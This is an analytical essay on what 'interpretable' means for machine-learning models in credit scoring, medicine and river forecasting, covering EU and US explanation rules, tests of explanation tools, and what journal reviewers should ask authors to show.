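European data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this means for credit scoring in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

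The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand a complicated formula. The court suggested that it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

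This goes further than an American notice has to. In the invented example, Regulation B would let the lender give only "credit utilisation" as the reason. A European explanation of the kind the court suggests might tell the applicant that she would have passed with utilisation of 22% or less.

Such statements have two advantages. They don't depend on a comparison group, and anyone with access to the model can check them by changing the number and running the model again. SHAP values are a poor basis for them, because they don't predict the effect of changing an input.

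But the lender still has to choose what to tell the applicant. She would also have passed with no recent inquiries, with about 17 years of history, or with one inquiry and 42% utilisation. These statements are all true, but some are much more useful to her than others. The lender could pick the smallest change or the one she could make soonest, and the court's suggestion doesn't specify which.

The ruling also prevents a company from refusing to provide information simply because it considers it a trade secret. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the company must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer may never see the formula, but the court or authority can check whether the explanation matches it.

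Zhong and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving reasons narrower than the real rule. Such reasons can include a fact that made no difference to the decision, which would be hard to reconcile with Regulation B's requirement that reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

### Testing explanation tools on credit models

A lender with an opaque model needs software that can find accurate reasons for refusing credit. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such software for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research organisation. JPMorgan Chase was among the project's funders. Seven technology companies ran their tools on the same credit models, and the research team also ran open-source tools.

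The four basic models were a logistic regression, a small neural network with a few inputs, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers trained them on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of American consumers. Four of the companies added their own models, such as a random forest.

The researchers judged the tools on three qualities:

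- *Fidelity*: does the tool reliably identify inputs that are related to the model's predictions or decisions?
- *Consistency*: do different tools identify the same inputs?
- *Usability*: does the information help someone do a task, such as improving an applicant's chance of approval or meeting a legal requirement?

They applied these tests to three tasks that lenders faced under American rules at the time: giving reasons for a refusal, checking whether a model disadvantaged a protected group and looking for an alternative if it did, and finding out how a model would behave when economic conditions changed.

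Some tools found relevant information for each of the three tasks, but no tool was best at all of them. The organisation's own summary, FinRegLab (2023), reports that some tools could reliably identify important inputs even in complex models, and that lenders can test tools systematically without knowing the "true" explanation. One simple test would be to change the inputs a tool named to values typical of approved applicants, rerun the model, and see whether the score improves more than it does after changing the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

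FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes its results as grounds for "cautious optimism". That seems about right for the question the researchers asked, because the results are good evidence that it is possible to get accurate information out of a complex credit model. They don't show whether a particular bank's tool works on its own model, so the bank would have to test that.

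Fidelity in this sense is also a lower standard than Regulation B's. A tool could list four inputs related to the prediction and miss a fifth that mattered more. A lender that relied on it would leave out a principal reason.

Disagreement between tools is harder to interpret. The companies made their own technical and regulatory decisions, so two tools could name different inputs and both be correct, like the methods in the worked example. The study's data provider also hid some input descriptions from the companies, which limited their use of expert knowledge in building their own models, a restriction banks wouldn't normally face.

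One of the three tasks has since lost some of its legal basis. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the "effects test", which concerned policies that disadvantaged a protected group even if the lender didn't intend it. Lenders can still use the tools to look for such effects, but they have less reason to under this regulation.

### What American bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to manage the risk that they are wrong. From 2011, the main American guidance on this was known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so papers that cite SR 11-7 as the current standard are out of date. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

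*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the agencies and the supervisor of national banks, describes the new guidance as "risk-based". The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on models or use complex ones. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A boosted-tree model that scores loan applications is neither, so it is presumably still covered.

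Seven months later, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says it sets no new supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners can use it to decide what to look at, and should look more closely at the more important uses of AI.

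The framework lets banks classify an AI system's risk by its possible consequences, how much human oversight it has and how much it decides for itself, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. An opaque model that chooses which customers get a newsletter could therefore count as less risky than a three-line score used to refuse mortgages. The contents list in OCC (2026) has 16 components, including testing, performance monitoring, documentation and transparency, but none is named for explainability.

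A bank could satisfy its supervisors on all of these points and still send an applicant an inaccurate notice. The people who validate a model need to know how it behaves across thousands of cases, including unusual ones, while the applicant needs to know about her own. Regulation B gives her a right to reasons whatever the supervisors' guidance says.

### Credit papers that leave out the applicant

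Research papers on predicting default rarely fit either purpose very well. Yang and colleagues, for example, don't say which of a lender's employees would use their SHAP ranking, or for what.

Suppose SHAP correctly finds that an outside credit score was the main reason an applicant was refused. This would be of little use to her, because she still wouldn't know what lowered the score. American law separately requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used, along with up to four or five key factors behind it. But according to the CFPB circular, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. A paper claiming that its method can produce those reasons would have to address refusals based on an outside credit score.

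The importance scores in *KACDP* have a simpler limitation because they describe the model as a whole. Credit card utilisation scored highly, but an applicant who uses 5% of her limit may have been refused for another reason, which the overall ranking can't show.

Even with an explainable boosting machine, the lender has to work out some of the reasons for a refusal. In the loan model with a term for the combination of loan amount and income, the points from that term belong to both inputs. Anyone can read the curve, but it doesn't show how to divide the points, so before writing a notice the lender has to decide whether to cite the amount, the income or the combination.

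No applicant is refused when a model forecasts share prices or exchange rates. The explanation might instead be for a trader deciding whether to follow a forecast, or a risk manager who wants to know when a strategy is likely to lose money. A list of influential inputs may help the trader judge one forecast. The risk manager needs to know how the model would behave in a market unlike the one it was trained on, and would learn more from testing it on simulated crises than from that list. Readers can't tell from the word "interpretable" which of these people could use the explanation.

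## What regulators require and what they should require

The main rules on AI in medicine, lending and water supply mostly require information that helps someone use, oversee or challenge a prediction. None of them requires a company to know how its model computes the prediction, and their wording is often loose enough that a SHAP plot can satisfy them.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. Some fall on the *provider*, who develops a system, and others on the *deployer*, such as the hospital or bank that uses it.

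The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the European Commission's current version of the text, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output, so the model can stay opaque. A nurse can interpret a temperature of 39.5 °C without knowing how the thermometer works. Similarly, a doctor can interpret a predicted 20% risk of death if she knows which patients and what period it covers, and how often such predictions come true.

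Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose model has no explanation feature apparently has nothing to describe. Article 13 is therefore closer to requiring providers to report validation than to requiring models to be "interpretable" in any of the five senses.

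A SHAP plot still fits the wording of Article 13 well. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as a direct way to provide the information on explaining outputs. The manual for a sepsis model could state that the screen shows the five inputs with the largest SHAP values, and the article doesn't expressly require a test of whether this helps anyone. The instructions do have to be correct, which gives some protection, since it would be false for the manual to call those inputs "the causes of the patient's risk".

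The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help.

The requirement is meant to catch mistakes, but a heat map or SHAP plot can satisfy its wording without doing that. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw a biased model's heat maps still did much worse than clinicians with no AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take little work but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which take far more. For example, a checklist would record that a hospital has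 heat maps, while an experiment would give its doctors some wrong predictions and count how many they reject.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions a human made based on the system's output.

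*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. A bank could list the inputs with the largest SHAP values as the "main elements" and come close to satisfying the wording of the requirement. But an applicant can't learn from SHAP values what would have changed the result, or whether a loan officer reviewed her case or just approved the model's recommendation.

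### Later dates and an old-model exemption

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

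The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but may have little effect yet. The section that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could cite the delay or the exemption to argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, and a court would have to decide whether it is right.

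The exemption also covers new copies of an old system. If a company sold one copy of a diagnostic model before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged when they should improve it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. She is right that little of substance changed for these three articles, since the Omnibus left their wording alone. But their explanation requirements hardly seem excessive, because so many of them apply only "where applicable" or "as appropriate".

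Technical standards could make the demands more specific. Companies that follow the EU's official standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of these standards, on quality management. So the EU still has no official measure of what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

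### Hospitals, banks and waterworks

A medical AI system is normally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Articles 13 and 14 will then apply to it. But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage but not most diagnosis. So a patient whose doctor used an AI system to diagnose pneumonia generally has no right to an explanation under the Act.

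The doctor's position could change too. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

All three articles cover systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data protection law gives that right to many refused applicants. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, acknowledges that this makes the added value of Article 86 questionable but argues that the article can still be useful. Article 86 probably matters most where a loan officer made the final decision, because the data protection right mainly covers automated decisions.

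For water supply, the Act covers only *safety components*, a category that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". The Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water system and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. An AI system that links water levels to the operation of locks also counts, as part of road traffic safety.

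Many forecasts fall outside. The Commission accepts that errors in a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could disrupt supply, but excludes it because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. A system that warns operators of power cuts also falls outside, because it is one precaution among several. By the same reasoning, a streamflow forecast that a reservoir manager weighs against other evidence would probably fall outside too. I find it hard to see why predicting a sewage overflow is different, and I think the final guidelines should explain this.

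Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. If a water company cut off a street because of an AI system's output, the Act would give residents no right to an explanation.

### Medical software in America, Canada and Britain

In June 2024 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published non-binding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how clearly the right information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result.

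Because the principles include a device's logic only when it is available, the maker of an opaque device can follow them by being open about everything else, such as which patients were missing from the training data. The maker could also offer a SHAP plot as the device's logic. But the principles recommend designing information around its users and the setting where they work, which is a reason to test the plot with clinicians.

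American law goes further for software that advises clinicians. Congress exempted this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a clinician's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The clinician must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

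The fourth condition comes closest of these rules to requiring a readable form. A clinician using a points score can check each fact, add up the points and see whether she agrees. If the software instead gives her a SHAP plot for a model of 300 boosted trees, she can check the facts but not how the model combined them. The FDA's guidance recommends describing the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and showing the information used for the individual patient. A developer could argue that a SHAP plot and a few paragraphs of description are enough. The wording might allow that, but the clinician would still be relying on the software to combine the facts, which is the most important step.

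The FDA loosened its guidance somewhat in January 2026. For example, it generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that fails these conditions isn't banned, but it loses its exemption and is regulated as a device, so its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. American law therefore partly treats explanation and validation as alternatives, since software can avoid FDA review if a clinician can check its reasoning. This is sensible as long as the FDA doesn't accept a SHAP plot as a substitute for reasoning a clinician can check. Otherwise, a model could avoid review because of an explanation that nobody has tested.

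| Rule | Nearest sense of "interpretable" | Would a SHAP plot satisfy the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | None required; feature attribution is optional | Yes, as an explanation feature |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None required | Partly, as an interpretation tool |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Readable inputs, by implication | Partly; it leaves out the system's role |
| Joint transparency principles | Any account of the logic, when available | Yes |
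| American exemption for clinical software | Readable inputs, and arguably readable form | Arguably, with a description of the algorithm |

No rule in the table requires named internal states or mechanistic understanding.

### River forecasts

River forecasters have no comparable duty to explain. Agencies that issue flood forecasts mostly rely on *verification*, which means comparing forecasts with what the river did. They run a model on past weather, count the floods it missed and the false alarms it raised, and measure how much warning it gave. The European Flood Awareness System, for example, publishes maps of its forecasts' skill for users.

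Forecasters have a practical use for named internal states. At American river forecast centres, a forecaster who sees that a conceptual model has too little snow can correct the snow store by hand and rerun the forecast. An ordinary LSTM has no labelled snow store to correct. This need comes from the way forecasters work, not from any law. Such corrections are also a good test of a store's name. If putting the measured snow into the "snow" store doesn't improve the forecast, the name is probably wrong.

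Federal flood insurance maps affect people's property, and under long-standing American rules, anyone who wants to revise one must use a program that a government agency has reviewed and accepted. The program must be documented, including its source code and manuals, and available to the people the map affects. A homeowner can therefore hire an engineer to rerun the calculation. A trained LSTM could meet the disclosure requirement because anyone can run a published network, even though nobody can understand how it reaches its output. A homeowner disputing a flood level may find it more useful to rerun the model with corrected data than to get an explanation.

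### Requiring readable models

Rudin has proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable models did on the same problem.

The best argument for such a rule is that a readable model serves all three purposes regulators usually have in mind. An applicant's lawyer can recalculate the score and dispute it. An auditor can find a pattern like the one for asthma without already suspecting it. After an accident, a court can see whether the fault was in the data, in the model's rule or in what the doctor did with the result.

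The main drawback of the rule is that it can reduce accuracy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients will deteriorate, and that for the same number of false alarms, a black box flags about 400 of them and a readable model about 380. The rule would then mean about 20 more missed patients, unless reading the model led to corrections that saved at least as many. Rudin's version avoids this by applying only when the two models perform equally well, but a company that prefers its black box could escape the rule by putting much less effort into the readable model.

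The rule would also need a definition of "readable". Without one, a company could comply by using an additive model with 4,456 terms, which nobody would read. For chest X-rays, there may be no readable model good enough to use.

### Requiring tested explanations

Regulators could instead let companies keep opaque models and require evidence that the explanations work. Europe wouldn't need a new law for this, because the standards still in development could specify tests for Articles 13 and 14. The appeal is that patients and borrowers would get the most accurate model and some account of its decisions.

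The effort needed to test an explanation depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to help people contest a decision, testing can take very little effort. Before a bank tells a refused applicant what would have changed the result, it can check the claim by rerunning the model, and it can do this for everyone it refuses. Testing only a sample is much less reassuring. If a tool names the right main reason for 95% of refused applicants and the bank refuses 20,000 people a year, 1,000 of them will get the wrong reason.

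For overseeing a medical system, the test has to involve clinicians and include wrong predictions, which makes it slow and expensive. Judging by the experiments so far, many products would probably fail. That is a reason not to require an explanation at the bedside until someone has shown that it helps, but it isn't a good reason to drop the test.

Companies might also choose tests they can't fail. If a standard accepted agreement with experts as evidence, almost every product would pass, and buyers would have an official reason to trust explanations that might be wrong.

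In liability cases, even tested explanations are fairly weak evidence, because the company being sued usually produced them. An independent expert would learn more by running the model than by reading the explanations.

### Requiring validation and monitoring only

The third option is to require proof that a model works and continues to work, with no duty to explain it. The argument for this is strong because validation measures what patients care about, works for any kind of model, and doesn't stop anyone from using a more accurate one. It can also find faults that no explanation would show, such as poor performance at a particular hospital.

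Validation works best when outcomes arrive quickly and for every case. A river gauge shows within days whether a forecast was right. Validation works much less well in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy people, none of them will appear in the bank's repayment records, so its monitoring results could look excellent. Validation therefore provides the least information about the people who most need to contest a decision.

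Medicine is somewhere in between. Hospitals learn who died, but treatment changes the outcome, which made asthma look protective. Nobody can wait for the outcomes of a reservoir that has to last until the 2080s.

Validation also does very little to help someone contest a decision. Knowing that the model is right about 90% of borrowers doesn't help a refused applicant, since she may be in the other 10%. Validation is more useful for deciding liability, because a court can ask whether the company tested its model on patients like the claimant and whether the hospital ignored a warning that the model's performance had dropped.

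### Matching the rule to the decision

I don't think any of the three should apply everywhere. For consumer credit, regulators should require either a readable model or a statement of what would have changed the decision, checked by rerunning the model on that applicant's file. For most medical systems, they should require validation and monitoring, and require the developer to look for faults by examining the model and changing its inputs. Bedside explanations should be optional until they pass a trial. Verification is enough for a daily river forecast, but developers of a model used to plan for a warmer climate should also have to show that it responds sensibly to warming.

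In all of these cases, regulators should also require companies to keep the exact version of the model and the inputs behind each important decision, so that an independent expert can rerun it later. This matters most for liability. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A company that has kept its model can try to rebut that presumption by running it. If the company has deleted that version, a SHAP plot from the day of the decision would be a poor substitute.

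## What reviewers should ask for

Journal reviewers often see a claim of interpretability before a hospital, bank or regulator does, and they can ask the authors to support it or reword it. They first need to find out which of the five senses the authors mean. For each sense, the table gives the least evidence that would support the claim, a result that should make the authors withdraw it, and wording they could use if they lack that evidence.

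| Sense | Claim in plain words | Least evidence | Result that refutes it | Wording without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable inputs | Experts know what every input measures | A definition, unit and source for each input, and who decides when to record it | Experts can't say what goes into an input, or its unit is wrong | "The model uses 28 routine clinical variables" |
| Readable form | A person can work out a prediction by hand | The whole model, its size, and a trial in which its intended readers work out new cases | Readers get wrong answers or run out of time | "An additive model with 4,456 terms" |
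| Feature attribution | The model relies most on these inputs | The method, its reference data, and a test that changing these inputs alters predictions more than changing others does | Changing other inputs matters just as much | "SHAP gave these inputs the largest shares" |
| Named internal state | This part of the model tracks soil moisture | A match with separate data that is clearly closer than a deliberately wrong model's | The wrong model matches about as well | "A store that we label soil moisture" |
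| Mechanistic understanding | We know how the model computes this | A correct prediction, made in advance, of what changing a part will do, and a comparison with equal changes elsewhere | The effect doesn't appear, or other changes have it too | "This part's activity rises and falls with snow depth" |

### The failures behind the table

When a paper claims that its model's inputs are readable, reviewers should ask for more than a list of their names. The flood-forecasting LSTM had an input for rainfall, which any hydrologist understands, but it treated each hourly rate as a whole day's rain. Authors also need to say who decides when to take a measurement, because the timing of a blood test can reveal that a doctor was worried. An outside credit score doesn't count as readable unless the authors can say what goes into it.

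The trial with readers is meant for models like the one for hospital readmission, which has 4,456 terms that nobody would read. For a five-line points score, printing the score with a worked example is probably enough.

Authors use attributions to make claims about both the model and the world. The test in the table supports only claims about the model. It's necessary because SHAP values can't reliably show what happens when an input changes. An author who calls the top inputs "key predictors" of a disease should also retrain the model on resampled data, since retraining can change the ranking. The author should also look for evidence from outside the model.

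The request for a comparison with a wrong model comes from the hybrid streamflow models, where the soil store in a deliberately implausible structure matched the reference data almost as well as the soil store in a sensible one. Claims about mechanisms need a similar comparison, because any large enough disturbance changes a network's output. The suggested wording for these claims follows Joshi and colleagues, who found that papers often describe a correlation as if it were a mechanism.

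### What the existing checklists require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a widely used reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, lists 27 items that authors should report, whether their model is a regression or a neural network. None of these items is an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions, so a paper could satisfy the whole checklist without a SHAP plot.

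Neither item 12e nor item 14 of the checklist requires transparent explanation, although Zhang and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial on interpretable risk models that the two items "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation". Under item 12e, authors specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model's performance, such as calibration, and to compare models if relevant. Under item 14, they describe any approaches they used to address fairness, and why. Zhang and colleagues describe item 12e correctly elsewhere in the tutorial. They also cite item 25, labelled "Interpretation", but that item is about interpreting the study's results.

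The mistake matters because an author could cite item 12e to justify adding a SHAP plot, and a reviewer could cite it to demand one.

TRIPOD+AI is useful for checking claims of interpretability. Item 22 requires enough detail about the model for others to make predictions for new patients, which would also let them change an input and rerun the model. Item 9b covers how and when staff measured each input. Item 6c covers the treatments patients received, which would have helped a reader understand the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

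REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research that uses machine learning in any science, concentrates on whether results are reproducible and valid. For example, it covers errors that let information from the test data into training, which a hydrologist should rule out before explaining why a model is accurate. FUTURE-AI, a set of international guidelines for medical AI, makes explainability one of its six principles. It recommends that developers establish whether users need explanations, then evaluate them.

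The most detailed tool for evaluating clinical explanations is CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics* because they thought TRIPOD+AI and similar guidelines didn't adequately cover how to evaluate explanations. The checklist asks authors to state what their explanations are for and to have clinicians or other users rate them on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and usefulness for action. It also asks authors to measure how confident they can be in an explanation, for instance by retraining the model with different random seeds, and how far different explanation methods agree.

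These last two requirements would catch many of the unstable rankings in applied papers. But much of CLIX-M measures plausibility. An explanation counts as coherent if it fits expert beliefs, and as "correct" if it matches a known right answer, such as the region of an image that shows the disease. If a network relied on a hospital's printed label instead of the lung, a heat map that faithfully highlighted the label would score badly, while one that wrongly highlighted the lung could score well. None of the 14 items specifically calls for changing an input and checking the explanation against the model's response.

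In the CLIX-M checklist, Brankovic and colleagues ask authors to discuss whether their method can capture causes and, if it can, to explain how they validated it. They call the checklist provisional and want a panel of experts to develop it further. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that no validated instrument yet covers both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

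*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a more general standard, under which an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It is *falsifiable* if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is *reproducible* if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on somewhat different data. It is *predictive* if people can use it to anticipate failures they haven't seen yet.

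One example is a translation model with a neuron (a single unit of the network) that makes it choose a masculine word. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which it represents. The streamflow networks have the same problem with temperature and potential evapotranspiration, which rise and fall together in the training data.

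Lee and colleagues draw mostly on language models, but their standard would suit applied papers well. It sets no thresholds, so a reviewer still has to decide how much a ranking can change and still count as reproducible. Reproducibility alone can also be misleading, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

### What referees asked two hydrology papers

*Hydrology and Earth System Sciences* publishes its referees' reports and the authors' replies, including those for two papers discussed earlier. These two exchanges show which requests produced new evidence, though they can't show what referees usually do.

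The first is about the hybrid models of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, whose 2023 submission suggested that the network made effective use of a well-structured conceptual model to predict soil moisture. Nearing, in *Review of HESS Manuscript Titled "To Bucket or not to Bucket?"*, pointed out that the LSTM might supply all the information about soil moisture while the buckets did nothing, and that the experiments couldn't distinguish the two possibilities. He asked why the submission didn't compare its results with those from the probe of Lees and colleagues, which had recovered soil moisture from an LSTM without any buckets.

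*Response to RC2* (2023) accepts that the buckets hadn't improved accuracy and agrees to add the comparison, but maintains that they had one advantage in not requiring a separately trained probe. All the models were then retrained so that the test periods matched, and the probe did slightly better than the hybrid. The final paper also gives the direct answers to its research questions that Nearing had found missing, and leaves out the sentence about making effective use of the conceptual model.

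The final paper still describes predicting untrained quantities as "one of the main benefits of hybrid models over purely data-driven ones", although Nearing had objected to almost the same sentence. He had also suggested fitting a probe to the LSTM inside the hybrid, but the paper compares the hybrid only with the separate LSTM that Lees and colleagues had probed. It is therefore still unclear how much the buckets contribute.

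Another referee, who stayed anonymous, called correlation a very weak measure for data that follow the seasons. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues kept it, replying that they wanted to compare how soil moisture changed, not its exact level. The referee had a good point, since even the implausible model later scored well on correlation. In *Author's response*, Acuña Espinoza told the editor that the paper's main points had not changed. That may be true, but readers can judge the buckets much better with the new comparison.

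The second exchange concerns the flood study that Ford and colleagues submitted in 2025 as *Can Weather Patterns Contribute to Predicting Winter Flood Magnitudes Using Machine Learning?* One referee asked them to define the inputs in their SHAP plots, such as aridity, so the first version hadn't fully met even the requirement for readable inputs. Another objected that latitude and longitude work mainly "as an address to identify each catchment", and recommended removing inputs that largely duplicated one another.

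*Response to Editor and Reviewers* compares four versions of the model: one with all its inputs, one without latitude and longitude, one without the weather patterns, and one without either group. Accuracy hardly differed between them, but the explanations did, with aridity becoming a dominant input once latitude and longitude were removed. Removing duplicate inputs as well reduced accuracy slightly nationwide, but in one region R² fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The response also acknowledges that SHAP values represent associations, not causes.

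They concluded that the final model relies on physically meaningful variables instead of "spatial proxies". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the model could also use aridity to identify where a river is. Testing the model on rivers left out of training would help to settle this, but they said they had too few extreme floods for that. A less demanding check would be to replace each river's fixed properties with arbitrary numbers and retrain. If the model did just as well, it would be hard to argue that it needed the physical meaning of those properties.

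The paper also gained the word "interpretable" during review, in its new title, *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*. One referee had suggested a new title, but neither had asked for that word. The editor accepted the revised paper after a second report from only the referee who had not suggested a new title. The referees greatly improved the evidence, but the claim in the title still became stronger.

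### Rewriting one abstract

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their tutorial with a study of *E. coli* infection among 52,554 intensive care patients. The researchers compared eight algorithms and chose a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between patients with and without the infection. They then ran SHAP on it. The abstract below is invented but uses the study's results. Suppose the paper reports no other tests of the explanation.

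> We developed an interpretable machine learning model using SHAP to predict *E. coli* infection in intensive care. The key predictors were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. The model gives clinicians a transparent view of each patient's risk and supports early intervention.

A reviewer could ask these questions in order:

1. *In which sense is the model interpretable?* The authors mention only SHAP, so they mean feature attribution. The 28 inputs may be readable too, but Zhang and colleagues say that interpreting this model required a post hoc method, so its form isn't.
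2. *When did staff record each input?* Sepsis is often a result of infection. If doctors diagnosed it after the *E. coli* infection began, the model may partly be recognising infections that patients already have. The authors should give the timing, or stop using the word "predict".
3. *Are the "key predictors" a claim about the model or about patients?* SHAP describes only the model, so a high rank for sedatives doesn't show that they cause infection.
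4. *Does the ranking match what the model does?* The authors could swap the values of the five top inputs between patients, do the same with five other inputs, and compare how much the predictions change. They could also repeat the analysis on 1,000 resamples, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Without these tests, they can only report what SHAP produced for one model.
5. *Did any clinicians use it?* "Gives clinicians transparent insight" and "supports early intervention" are claims about people, and the paper has no trial to support them.
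6. *How well did a readable model do?* Logistic regression was one of the eight algorithms. If it was nearly as accurate, the authors could publish its weights and offer that model instead.

Without new experiments, the authors could write:

> We trained a support vector machine to identify *E. coli* infection in intensive care patients from 28 clinical variables. In data from one centre, its AUC was 0.745 (95% confidence interval 0.726 to 0.764). Gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium had the largest average contributions to the model's output, as estimated by SHAP. We did not test whether this ranking is stable or helps clinicians, and it does not show what causes infection.

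The new version drops "interpretable", keeps all the study's findings, and adds the model's accuracy. It should also include the result for logistic regression. More tests could strengthen the claim. For example, if the same five inputs ranked highest in 940 of 1,000 resamples, that result could replace the admission that this hadn't been checked.

### Cost, fit and box-ticking

Some of these tests take a lot of work. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues told a referee that they had used only 60 rivers partly to limit computation, because calibrating three conceptual models in three ways for each river already required 540 calibrations. The final paper covers 669 rivers, with two calibration methods instead of three, but not every team has the time or computers to expand a study that much.

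A trial with clinicians is expensive, but authors need one only if they claim that clinicians can understand or use something. Other tests are much easier. Anyone who can produce a SHAP plot already has the model and data needed to change an input and rerun the model. Authors can always choose the more modest wording in the table instead, which takes a few minutes, but this works only if editors don't then reject the paper for sounding less impressive.

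The tests also suit some fields better than others. Hydrologists often lack the records to test a soil store properly, and should then give it a neutral name. Credit researchers often work with secret models that a reviewer can't rerun, although the journal could ask an independent analyst to do it. Brankovic and colleagues note that there may be no right answer to compare with medical explanations that describe what would have changed a prediction. But the lender or hospital can check such an explanation by rerunning the model. The table allows for these differences because the evidence needed depends on the claim, so a hydrologist who makes no claim about users doesn't need a user study.

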